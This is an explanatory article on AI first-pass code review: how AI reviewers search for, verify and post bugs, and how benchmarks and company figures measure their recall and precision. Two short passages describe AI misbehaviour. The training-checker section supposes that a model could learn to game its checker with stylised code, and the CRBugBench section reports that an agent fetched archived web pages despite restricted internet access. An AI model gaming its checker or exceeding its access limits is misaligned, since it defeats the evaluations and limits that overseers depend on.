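# AI First-Pass Code Review: Trust, Human Oversight and Reliability

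## Code review, and what changes when an AI reads first

In code review, someone other than the author checks a proposed change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the practice goes back to Fagan's 1976 paper on formal inspections at IBM, which ran from planning through preparation and inspection to rework and follow-up, and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Code review today is much lighter. Reviewers open the change in a web tool when they have time and type comments next to the lines that concern them. Many teams now add a first-pass review, in which an AI reviewer (a language-model system) reads the change and reports possible problems before a human reviewer reads it.

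### From writing to merge

Suppose an online shop gives no discount to customers at membership level 1, 10% at levels 2 to 4, and 25% from level 5 up. A developer rewrites the function that looks up the discount, and the new condition gives 10% only to levels above 2 and below 5. Customers at level 2 now get nothing. This is a logic error, because the program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted this bug in an experiment on human reviewers.

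The developer, now the author of a change, opens a pull request, which contains the diff (the lines the change adds and removes) and usually a description of its purpose. Continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests every change, starts immediately. A test for a level-2 customer would fail and the author would fix the condition, but nobody wrote that test, so every check passes.

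Next, the author or the tool picks one or more reviewers. They read the diff and comment on particular lines, and the author replies and revises, until the reviewers accept or reject the change or someone closes it (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). To accept a change, reviewers record an approval, which the repository (the store of shared code) requires before the change can merge. Meta's engineers follow the same steps, but they call the whole pull request a diff and say they "land" it instead of merging it.

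Checking continues after the merge. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that new code at Meta goes out in stages while engineers watch logs for trouble. If level-2 customers start complaining, the shop's team can revert the change, which means undoing the merge. A fault that makes a live service fail counts as a production incident.

The AI reviewer usually runs alongside CI, as soon as a pull request opens. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes a fairly typical arrangement at Cortex, a company that sells software to engineering teams. A bot runs several specialist reviewers over every pull request, including one for security and one for performance, then estimates how much human effort the change deserves. The bot can request changes, but a person always gives the approval. On the team that builds Claude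 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the AI starts earlier and has reviewed and fixed most changes before anyone asks a person to look. Meta lets some low-risk diffs land without a human reading them.

For the discount bug, a good AI reviewer would compare the condition with the written rule above it and post a single finding that level 2 gets no discount.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer, human or machine, finds bugs. Suppose ten pull requests contain 20 bugs between them, and a reviewer leaves 15 comments. Twelve of the comments each point to a different real bug, and three are wrong. Recall is the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of findings that are correct, here 12 out of 15, or 80%.

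It's easy to raise precision or recall at the expense of the other. If the same reviewer were set to comment more freely, it might leave 30 comments, 16 of them right. Recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to 53%. The team would catch four more bugs, but its developers would have to read and dismiss 14 false alarms instead of three.

Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires checking the comments. Measuring recall requires knowing about every bug, including those no one found, and in ordinary code nobody does. Researchers get around this by planting bugs or by using old changes whose bugs came to light later. The same problem applies to human reviewers, which is one reason good figures on them are scarce.

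### What human reviewers catch

Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that review has two purposes, to find and fix problems before they ship and to build a shared understanding of the code across the team. Somebody who has read a colleague's changes for a year can fix that colleague's code at short notice. Adams and colleagues add that developers take more care with their code because peers will look at it.

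An AI reviewer can take over much of the bug-finding without any teammate learning anything. Some evidence suggests that developers are already learning less from review. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Of the 322 who answered this part, half agreed that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches since AI began helping authors write code, and 28% disagreed. These answers reflect developers' perceptions, and they concern AI that writes code as much as AI that reviews it.

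Developers still see finding defects as the main purpose of code review, according to interview studies summarized in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020). But most of the defects that reviews find make the code harder to understand or modify without affecting what the software visibly does. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, and three quarters were of this kind.

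*The End of Code Review* goes further and cites Czerwonka and colleagues for the conclusion that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. This conclusion helps the paper's case for replacing human inspection with coding agents. It seems too strong as a general statement, because a quarter of the defects in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study is still about 190 functional bugs from 32 reviews.

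The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives about the clearest measure of how many bugs human reviewers catch. They asked 106 developers to review a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, without telling them that it contained two bugs. One was the discount error. The other was a missing "break" statement in a list of shipping rates by country, which added the default surcharge to UK orders on top of their own. About half of the developers found each bug (52 found one and 50 found the other).

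These were short files, and either bug is plain to see once someone points it out. But the participants had never seen the code before and would never have to maintain it. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* summarises older work by Porter and colleagues, which found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review turned up. A senior engineer on familiar code may well do better than 50%. Still, anyone who hears that an AI reviewer misses a third of the bugs in some test should ask what people would have missed in the same test.

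File order also mattered. Half of the participants saw the discount file first and half saw it last, and the odds of finding its bug were 64% lower when the file came last. So if 60% of reviewers would catch the bug when its file came first, about 35% would catch it when the file came last. The missing "break" showed no such effect, so file order doesn't affect the detection of every kind of bug equally.

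Five files is a modest change. The best-known evidence on larger ones comes from Cisco, where 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months, as Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear Software, told Dr. Dobb's. Smart Bear's own account, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, reports that defects found per line fell sharply once a review went above 200 lines, and advises reviewers to take on no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. Smart Bear sold the review tool that Cisco was using, which is one reason for caution. Another is that nobody knew how many bugs the code contained, so the study measured defects found per line, not the share of all defects that reviewers caught. Large changes may have fewer bugs per line if they include a lot of boilerplate. Tired reviewers are the likelier explanation for the drop, but the Cisco data can't show which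 is right.

Later work on open-source projects supports the idea that reviewers' attention is limited. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to roughly 60% over ten extra files.

They also checked which files turned up in later bug fixes, as a rough sign of bugs that review had missed. Pull requests of around ten files did best, and both very small and very large ones did worse, which doesn't fit well with the standard advice to keep every change as small as possible. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later. This could mean that comments don't prevent many bugs, or that reviewers comment most on code that is already risky. Either way, a large number of comments is weak evidence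 that a change is safe, and the same caution should apply when a machine writes the comments.

### More code than people can read

Human review was patchy, but for a long time there were enough people to do it. Coding agents, which write and test whole changes on their own, have changed that. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year, and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of the rise in diffs to agentic AI. If both increases held for the same diffs, each developer would be sending out about three times as much code as the year before. Over the same period, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting.

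The growth at Anthropic is steeper. Anthropic (2026) says that it merged around 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September into its monorepo, the single large repository that holds much of the company's code. The September figure looks closer to a best day than to a monthly average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average, and no plausible amount of hiring would let people read all of that code line by line.

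Meta and Anthropic build AI models and are hardly typical employers of programmers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a Harvard study of 718 companies that use an engineering analytics platform, is a better source for ordinary firms. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks teams closed, did not increase significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. The extra code got stuck in review, which took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

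Some of these problems predate AI. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites a 2016 study at Microsoft in which 911 developers ranked the size of reviews among their top three difficulties, and only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their change. AI has made changes bigger, and the median pull request grew by 64% in data from DX, the company that publishes Houck's newsletter.

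The obvious response is to have another AI read the code first, and reviewing is now one of many development jobs that AI does. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of these, 90% reported using AI to write new code, 75% to write tests and 55% to review code. Current use is probably higher. Meta's RACER agent, for example, removes dead code, writes tests, moves code from one framework to another, and revises its own diffs when a human reviewer comments on them. A companion mode looks for problems on code-quality dashboards, assigns reviewers and manages the queue of waiting diffs. When Adams and colleagues wrote about RACER, it was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

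It is less clear whether an AI reviewer reduces the load on human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try an AI reviewer, which would hide a real benefit.

### The LeadDev survey

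LeadDev's AI Code Review Report 2026 gives the most detailed recent picture of how teams are coping. Kerner (2026) summarised it in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* in late November. The sample was 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed the survey. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI code reviewer and benefits from any finding that human review is overwhelmed.

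Forty-five percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. Thirty-eight percent thought that review cycles had slowed, while 25% thought they had sped up. The sponsor's commercial interest is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution, though the direction agrees with the findings of Chen and Stratton, who used activity logs and had no review tool to sell.

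In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote. But 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. The weak point is how well those people understand what they read. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In answer to another question, 58% said they grasped the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

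Few of these organisations could say whether AI review is helping them. Only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Thirty percent tracked their use of AI tokens, the units of text by which vendors usually charge, while 22% tracked the defects that got past review and reached production.

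## How an AI reviewer turns a change into a list of findings

Anthropic sells an AI reviewer called Code Review, which works on GitHub pull requests. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, when a pull request opens, several agents (separate runs of the model, each with its own task) search it for bugs at the same time. A verification step checks each suspected bug and discards those it can't confirm. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the remaining bugs by severity, and posts them on the pull request.

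Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes a code reviewer. The reviewer's developers have explained some of their design choices in detail, including how they decide whether a suspected bug is worth a developer's time.

### What the model gets to read

The quickest way to review a change is to give the model only the diff. OpenAI's guide for teams building their own reviewer on Codex includes a sample script that gives the model more context. The script writes a prompt with the review instructions, a list of the changed files, and the diff with five unchanged lines on either side of each edit. It also checks out the whole repository with the change applied, so the model can open any other file, though it can't edit any.

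Five lines of context might be enough to find the discount bug in the online shop if the rule about membership levels is in a comment just above the condition. If the rule is in a pricing document in another folder, a model that sees only the diff cannot determine that level 2 should get 10%. Anthropic's training course *ai in the pr review loop* includes a similar example, in which a change to insurance software makes a panel fetch claim data every time it redraws. A plan stored in the repository requires the panel to cache the data, because the service behind it allows only 50 requests a second. The change looks harmless in the diff, so a reviewer has to open the plan to find the problem.

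*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI reviewer does better with access to the repository and the ability to run code. People judged the AI's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, OpenAI's GPT-5 model found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With both repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

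Extra information can raise both recall and precision, as happened here, whereas a reviewer that merely comments more freely gains recall and loses precision. Suppose a change removes a function's check that a customer's record exists. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess whether the program could now crash. A reviewer with the whole repository can look up every place that calls the function. If all the callers make the same check themselves, there is nothing to report. If one doesn't, the reviewer has found a real bug and can name the line where it happens.

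Trębacz and colleagues added repository access and code execution together, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed. Whatever access the reviewer has, it will still lack some information. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) pointed out that the reviewer often lacks the full environment in which the code will run and doesn't know what the developer intended, so it still has to make "calculated guesses".

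### Searching for bugs

Each of Anthropic's agents looks for a different class of problem. Together they cover logic errors, security holes, broken edge cases, and regressions (things that worked before the change and now fail). According to Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, large or complex changes get more agents and a deeper read, while trivial ones get a light pass.

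By default, the agents concentrate on bugs that would break a live service and ignore formatting and missing tests. In the discount change, Code Review wouldn't report the missing test for level 2. A team that wants missing tests reported can ask for this in a file called REVIEW.md, which every agent receives as its highest-priority instruction. According to the documentation, a team might also add rules such as a ban on email addresses in log files, but a long file dilutes the rules that matter most.

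An agent that can read the whole repository will also find bugs that were there before the change. During early testing, Code Review checked a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. It found an older bug in neighbouring code that the change happened to touch. A mismatch between data types was silently wiping the store of encryption keys at every sync. A human reviewer scanning the diff wouldn't immediately have gone looking for this bug.

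This can go too far. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own Claude Code team, a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. OpenAI's sample prompt avoids this by telling the model to flag only issues that the pull request introduces. A model following this instruction strictly would not have reported the TrueNAS bug. Anthropic lets the agents report old bugs under a separate label, so that authors can see which problems their change introduced. This seems better for serious bugs like that one, although somebody still has to read the extra comments.

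### Trying to prove a suspicion wrong

Trębacz said in the talk that a model told to list every possible issue in a change will list a lot of them, many of them wrong. The next step is to check each suspected issue and drop the ones that don't hold up.

Running the code is often the most direct test. For the discount bug, a reviewer could call the function for membership levels 1 to 5 and compare the results with the rule. Level 2 would return no discount instead of the required 10%, which would confirm the bug. The same run would return 25% for level 5, so if an agent had suspected that those customers were getting only 10%, the reviewer could drop that finding.

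Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking code this way can take much less computing than writing it. A model may have to search through many possible approaches to write a correct change, but it may need only one good test to show that a change is wrong. The researchers tested a new reviewer on bugs in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, and varied how much thinking the new reviewer could do. It found a large share of the serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. More thinking mainly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, which is how well a reviewer's confidence matches how often it is right. Because a similar system had already found all of these bugs, the test is weak evidence of how well the reviewer would find harder ones.

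According to Anthropic's documentation, its verification step checks each suspected bug against how the code actually behaves. Anthropic's latest announcement, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), says that Code Review verifies findings "adversarially", which implies that the verifier tries to disprove each one. Wang reports that several verifiers vote on each finding on the Claude Code team.

Some made-up numbers show why a vote might help. Suppose the agents flag 40 possible bugs, and 10 are real. One verifier that passes 90% of real bugs and 30% of false ones would leave nine real bugs and nine false alarms. A majority vote of three such verifiers would leave nearly all ten real bugs and six or seven false alarms. But this assumes that the verifiers make their mistakes independently. If they all run on the same model, they will tend to misjudge the same code, and the vote will help less than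 in this example.

### When a finding is worth posting

Even after these checks, the reviewer can't be certain about most of its findings, and each one it posts takes up somebody's time. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for weighing this. A finding has the value

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it's wrong. The cost saved is the harm the bug would have done if merged. The cost of checking is the same either way, because the author has to check the finding whether it's right or wrong. The cost of a false alarm is the further damage a wrong finding does, for instance if the author "fixes" working code or starts to ignore the reviewer. The reviewer should post a finding only if the total is above zero.

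OpenAI's team doesn't attach numbers to the rule, but suppose a finding takes 10 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 20. The total is then above zero when P(correct) is greater than 30 ÷ (minutes saved + 20). A finding that would save the team 120 minutes is worth posting at any confidence above about 21%. One that would save 15 minutes is worth posting only above about 86%. One that would save 10 minutes or less is never worth posting, even if the reviewer is certain, because checking it takes at least as long as the time it would save.

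The bar is lower when findings are quicker to check, which is a good reason to write them carefully. If the reviewer includes a test that fails because of the bug, the author might need only two minutes to confirm it, and the bar for the 15-minute bug drops from 86% to about 63%. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Ship*, each Code Review finding describes the problem, what triggers it, and the fix in a few sentences, and authors can expand a longer explanation of how the system verified it.

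The rule can filter out real bugs that the reviewer has detected. Suppose that across several pull requests the reviewer identifies ten possible bugs, each of which would waste an hour if real, and gives each a 30% chance of being real. Under the same assumptions as before, the threshold for an hour-long bug is 37.5%, so the reviewer posts none of them. About three of the ten are real, but the pull request authors see clean reviews.

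Trębacz and colleagues chose to accept "modestly reduced recall" in return for comments that developers would trust, arguing that people stop using a noisy tool. That is probably the right choice for a tool that comments on every pull request. But a review with no comments then means only that the tool found nothing it was confident enough to report, and they warn that teams could start to treat it as a guarantee of safety. In the talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer in this way.

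The rule also works only if the reviewer's confidence is well calibrated. If findings rated at 80% are right only half the time, the reviewer will post many comments that aren't worth posting. OpenAI's sample script has the model give each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1, then posts every finding with its score in the comment. Any filtering therefore happens earlier, when the model follows the prompt's instructions to report only actionable issues and avoid trivial ones. A team could add its own cutoff, but it would first need to check how often findings at each score are right.

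Both companies let customers adjust which findings get reported. Developers who run Anthropic's reviewer on their own machines can choose an effort level. The low and medium levels report only the findings the model is most confident in, while the higher levels cover more and include some less certain findings. A team can also use REVIEW.md to tell Code Review to comment on a folder of minor scripts only when it's nearly certain and the problem is severe, or to cite the exact line that proves any claim about the code's behaviour. Codex takes similar instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. A payments team would sensibly choose different settings from someone tidying a personal research notebook.

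### Why a checker used in training should flag more

OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code. The model writes a solution, the checker scores it, and training adjusts the model to produce more solutions that score well. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this kind of checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises many more false alarms than a developer would tolerate.

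The posting rule helps to explain this. No person reads the checker's output during training, so checking takes almost no human time. A false alarm gives one good solution too low a score, which does little harm among a very large number of solutions. If checking takes no time and a false alarm is as bad as losing five minutes, the bar for a 15-minute bug drops from 86% to 25%. But missing a bug rewards the model for buggy code and may teach it to write more.

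The checker also has an easier job in training, because it can use extra information about the task and check whether the code does what the instructions asked. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description, and will sometimes be wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues expect that if OpenAI used one checker both to train models and to review code for developers, it could fail at both. A sensitive checker would give developers too many false alarms, while one that flagged less would miss too many bugs in training. A model might also learn to pass the checker by writing overly cautious or stylised code, which would annoy users. OpenAI therefore treats the reviewer that developers see as a separate training task.

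### Ranking and posting

When several agents read the same lines, they often report the same bug. One might describe a missing permission check as a security hole and another as a logic error. Code Review merges these duplicates so the author doesn't have to read and answer the same point twice.

It then gives each finding one of three labels. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging. "Nit" means a minor issue worth fixing that shouldn't hold up the change. "Pre-existing" means a bug that was already in the code. The missing level-2 discount would presumably count as Important, since customers would pay the wrong price. Teams can change these definitions. Anthropic suggests limiting the number of nits in each review, since a text or settings file can always be polished further.

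OpenAI's sample reviewer produces a similar list in a fixed format that other software can read. Each finding has a title of up to 80 characters, an explanation, a confidence score, a priority from 0 to 3, and the relevant file and lines. The model must also label the whole change "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect" and give its confidence in that verdict. The prompt includes a warning that comments with wrong line numbers will be rejected.

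Code Review posts each finding next to the relevant line and adds a summary. It also adds an entry to the pull request's automated checks, beside the CI results. This entry is always "neutral", so it neither approves the change nor blocks it. A team that wants Important findings to block a merge has to set this up in its own CI, using a count of findings that Code Review provides. According to Wang, the Claude Code team blocks merges while findings are open.

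A review that crashes or times out also gets the neutral status. The entry's title then shows the error, but Code Review posts no findings and doesn't retry automatically, and the author can still merge. Someone who only looks for comments on the code could easily mistake a failed review for a clean one.

### Anthropic's figures

When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, it had been running the system on nearly all of its own pull requests. Before it started using the system, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and afterwards 54% did. Some of this increase was bound to happen, because adding a reviewer that reads everything and comments whenever it finds something means more pull requests will have comments. Anthropic didn't define "substantive", and the figures don't show how many bugs remained in the code. Tests on known bugs are a better way to measure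 that.

Findings were much more common on large changes. The reviewer reported issues on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 per pull request, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5.

Large changes had fewer findings per line. Half an issue in under 50 lines is more than 10 per 1,000 lines, while 7.5 issues in over 1,000 lines is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. Human reviewers at Cisco showed a similar drop, and fatigue was the most likely explanation. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired in that sense, so the drop at Anthropic may have another cause. Large changes may contain more boilerplate and fewer bugs per line, or the system may search each line of them less thoroughly, but Anthropic's figures don't show which.

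The company also described a one-line change to a live service, the kind that usually gets a quick approval. Code Review marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication, which checks who is logging in. The engineer fixed the bug before merging and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

According to the launch figures, engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This counts only the findings that an engineer judged wrong and chose to mark, so it doesn't establish a precision of over 99%. An engineer who ignores a bad comment, or makes a harmless edit because that's quicker than arguing, doesn't add to the count. If 100 out of 1,000 findings are wrong and engineers mark eight of them, the share marked incorrect is 0.8%, while the true error rate is 10%.

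Engineers may also misjudge the findings they do look at. Trębacz described several times when a Codex comment on her own code looked wrong to her, and she discovered it was right only after an hour of digging. Engineers must sometimes make the opposite mistake too, and accept a plausible comment about a bug that doesn't exist. OpenAI's figure of over 80% positive reactions has a similar weakness, since it counts only the people who chose to react.

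To measure the error rate properly, engineers would have to check a random sample of all the findings, including those that nobody reacted to. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge its reviewer's comments, but Trębacz said they found it very difficult to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Counting how often authors change their code after a comment requires no ratings, but authors sometimes change code that was fine.

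### Price, speed and recent changes

In March, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25, with larger changes costing more. Anthropic's documentation, updated in July 2026, gave the same averages but still described Code Review as a research preview. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the product has since become generally available and that customers can now choose a Quick, Standard or Deep review for each repository. The older averages may therefore be a poor guide to current costs and review times.

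Anthropic has also changed its position on approval. In March it said that Code Review wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". Code Review still only reports findings, but in November Anthropic released a test version of a separate agent, Claude Approvals, which can use those findings to approve routine changes if the team's written policy allows it.

The total cost also depends on how often the reviewer runs. A team can have it review each pull request once, only on request, or every time the author uploads new code. The last setting lets Code Review check the author's fixes and close resolved comments, but the team pays for every run. Each run can also produce new minor findings, which lead to more edits and another run. Anthropic suggests telling the reviewer to report only Important findings after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round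 seven on style alone". InfoQ reports that one pull request on the Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At the average prices Anthropic gave in March, that many reviews would have cost a customer at least $750.

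## How many known bugs AI reviewers catch

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, tested AI reviewers on CRBugBench, their collection of 1,800 review tasks, each built around a change with a known bug. They wanted to know how close current tools are to a "lights-off" software factory, where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

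### How CRBugBench works

A thousand of the tasks come from 98 popular open-source projects on GitHub. In half of these tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half, people found it only later.

The researchers collected 1.4 million review threads to find bugs that reviewers had caught. They filtered out bot comments and other obvious noise, drew a sample from each project, and had a language model remove threads about things like style, naming or tests. Of 8,639 sampled threads, 865 described a bug that the code's author then fixed.

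Bugs found after the merge take more work, because someone has to work out which change introduced them. The researchers started from pull requests that fixed a reported bug, then used the "git blame" command to find which earlier change had last touched the lines that the fix changed or deleted. For example, if the online shop repaired its discount condition in June, git blame on that line could lead back to a March pull request in which the developer rewrote the function.

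This method, called SZZ, can pick the wrong change. If a colleague had reformatted the discount file in April, git blame would point to the reformatting. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 check each pairing of a fix with an earlier change, which removed 432 of 1,168 pairs. After further screening, they kept 500 tasks of each kind.

In each task, the AI reviewer gets the pull request's title, description and diff, and the repository as it stood at the time. The researchers deleted the later history so that the reviewer couldn't look up the fix, and they didn't tell it that the change contained a bug. The reviewer writes a list of findings, most severe first. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug. The researchers judged 40 samples by hand and almost always agreed with the vote.

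The researchers inspected 40 of the benchmark's bugs and judged three invalid, because either the report didn't describe a concrete defect or a reviewer couldn't have detected it from the available context. A flawless reviewer might therefore score only a little over 90%. The researchers also restricted internet access, but the best agent fetched about 25 archived web pages during one task. An AI-assisted check of the agents' logs found no cheating.

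### Results on open-source code

The best agent was Claude Opus 5 running in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding tool. It listed the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of tasks. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. A review cost $2.97 on average and took about ten minutes.

Recall rose by 24 points between February and July 2026, the period that Yang and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the start of that period, caught 47.7% of the bugs. Part of the gain came from longer reviews, as Opus 4.6 listed just over two findings per change and Opus 5 listed about six. If only the top finding counts, recall rose from 36% to 42%.

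A test with Opus 4.8 helps separate the two effects. With the standard prompt, it caught 58.3% of the bugs in its top five findings. When asked for a more comprehensive list, it caught 64.1%, at about 10% higher cost. Asking for more findings therefore closed some, but not all, of the gap with Opus 5.

Running several agents on each change was a less efficient way to find more bugs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, merging the findings from five separate reviews raised recall by less than five points and cost more than five times as much. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna still caught 78% as many bugs as Opus 5, at 21% of the cost.

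These figures all measure recall, and CRBugBench can't show how many false alarms the agents raised. Every change in the benchmark contains a bug, so it never tests whether an agent reports nothing on a clean change. Each task also has only one known bug. If Opus 5 lists six findings and one matches that bug, the other five could be unrecorded bugs, trivial complaints, or mistakes.

To test its in-house AI reviewer, the delivery company DoorDash built a benchmark that does include clean changes. Its engineers annotated possible findings on their own past pull requests. When the annotations disagreed with an AI judge, the team checked the evidence again to settle the disagreement. On 105 pull requests, DoorDash's reviewer reached 53.6% recall and 87.0% precision, with severe bugs counting for more. A different combination of models reached 65.2% recall and 89.2% precision.

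This suggests that an AI reviewer can find more than half of the recorded bugs without overwhelming developers with false alarms. But DoorDash measured recall against the combined set of findings it had confirmed as real. Bugs that no person or tested system reported don't count as missed, so true recall is probably lower.

### Bugs that people had missed

The 64.2% figure is the best indication of what AI review could add, because those 500 bugs had all reached the shared code. Opus 5 identified 321 of them from the original changes. Some of the changes may have had only a quick human review, or none, but the warnings would still have helped the developers if they had acted on them.

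Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from the design of the benchmark, which contains 500 bugs that people caught and 500 that they missed, so these figures don't show that the agent is better than people at catching bugs.

People would have outscored Opus 5 on a different mix of bugs. If the researchers had chosen 800 bugs that people caught and 200 that they missed, people would have scored 80% and Opus 5, with the same success rate on each kind as before, about 77%. Yang and colleagues note that the two kinds were about equally common in their data, but those counts depend on how they searched and filtered, and exclude bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

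A fair comparison would give human reviewers and AI agents the same code changes, with bugs chosen in advance. Fregnan and colleagues ran such a test with people only, and about half of the participants found each bug. That rate isn't comparable to Opus 5's 71.9%, because the code and the bugs were different.

Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. A team that replaced its human reviewers with the agent would therefore miss some bugs that they would have caught, even if it caught more bugs overall.

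### Private code

The other 800 tasks come from two large private repositories, which Yang and colleagues call "our internal repositories". These average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. The researchers tested four of the strongest models on these tasks and report that performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

They don't define that percentage, and the scores behind it appear only in a chart. It probably means percentage points, because they report other performance changes that way. For example, they describe the gain from the more comprehensive prompt as 5.8%, which matches Opus 4.8's rise from 58.3% to 64.1%. If the largest drop was Opus 5's, its recall on private code would be about 46%, or about 54% if the figure is a proportion instead.

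Fewer of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff, which accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that models also lack knowledge specific to those products. The open-source scores may also be too high. The researchers removed later fixes from the repositories, but those fixes are public, and some of the models may have seen them in training. A company using an AI reviewer on private code should expect results closer to the lower figures.

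### Two benchmarks with much lower scores

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at the software company Nutanix tested eight review agents and one commercial product. The strongest agents found only about a third of known bugs. The researchers started from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues and fixes used to test whether AI can repair code. Like Yang and colleagues, they used git blame to trace each bug back to an earlier pull request. The agents then reviewed 174 of these pull requests, all from Python projects.

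The eight agents were four models, each run in two ways. In one, the model read the diff once and wrote its comments. In the other, it also checked its own review for bugs it had missed, and every model found more of the known bugs this way. With this extra step, GPT-5-mini found 33.7% and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%, the two best results. The commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful, so the quality of its comments is a very misleading guide to how many bugs it catches.

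In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) introduce c-CRAB, a benchmark that measures whether AI reviewers raise the same problems as human reviewers. They started with 1,313 human comments and dropped those that weren't specific and checkable, such as questions and praise. For each remaining comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed once the code's author had dealt with the comment. The final benchmark has 234 tests for 184 pull requests.

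Each AI reviewer writes comments, a separate coding agent edits the code in response, and the tests run on the edited code. Claude Code's reviews led to a pass on 32.1% of the tests, Devin's on 24.8%, PR-Agent's on 23.1% and Codex's on 20.1%. Together, the four tools' reviews led to a pass on 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100% only because the researchers kept just the human comments that the coding agent could turn into a passing edit.

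The scoring can fail a reviewer that finds the right problem but suggests a different fix. In one change, a new database field limited entries to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked the author to use a "TextField", which has no such limit. Claude Code also pointed out that 200 characters might be too few, but it suggested allowing 400 or documenting the limit. The test checked for the word "TextField" in the code, so Claude Code failed. The human's solution was better, but a developer would have learned about the problem from either comment.

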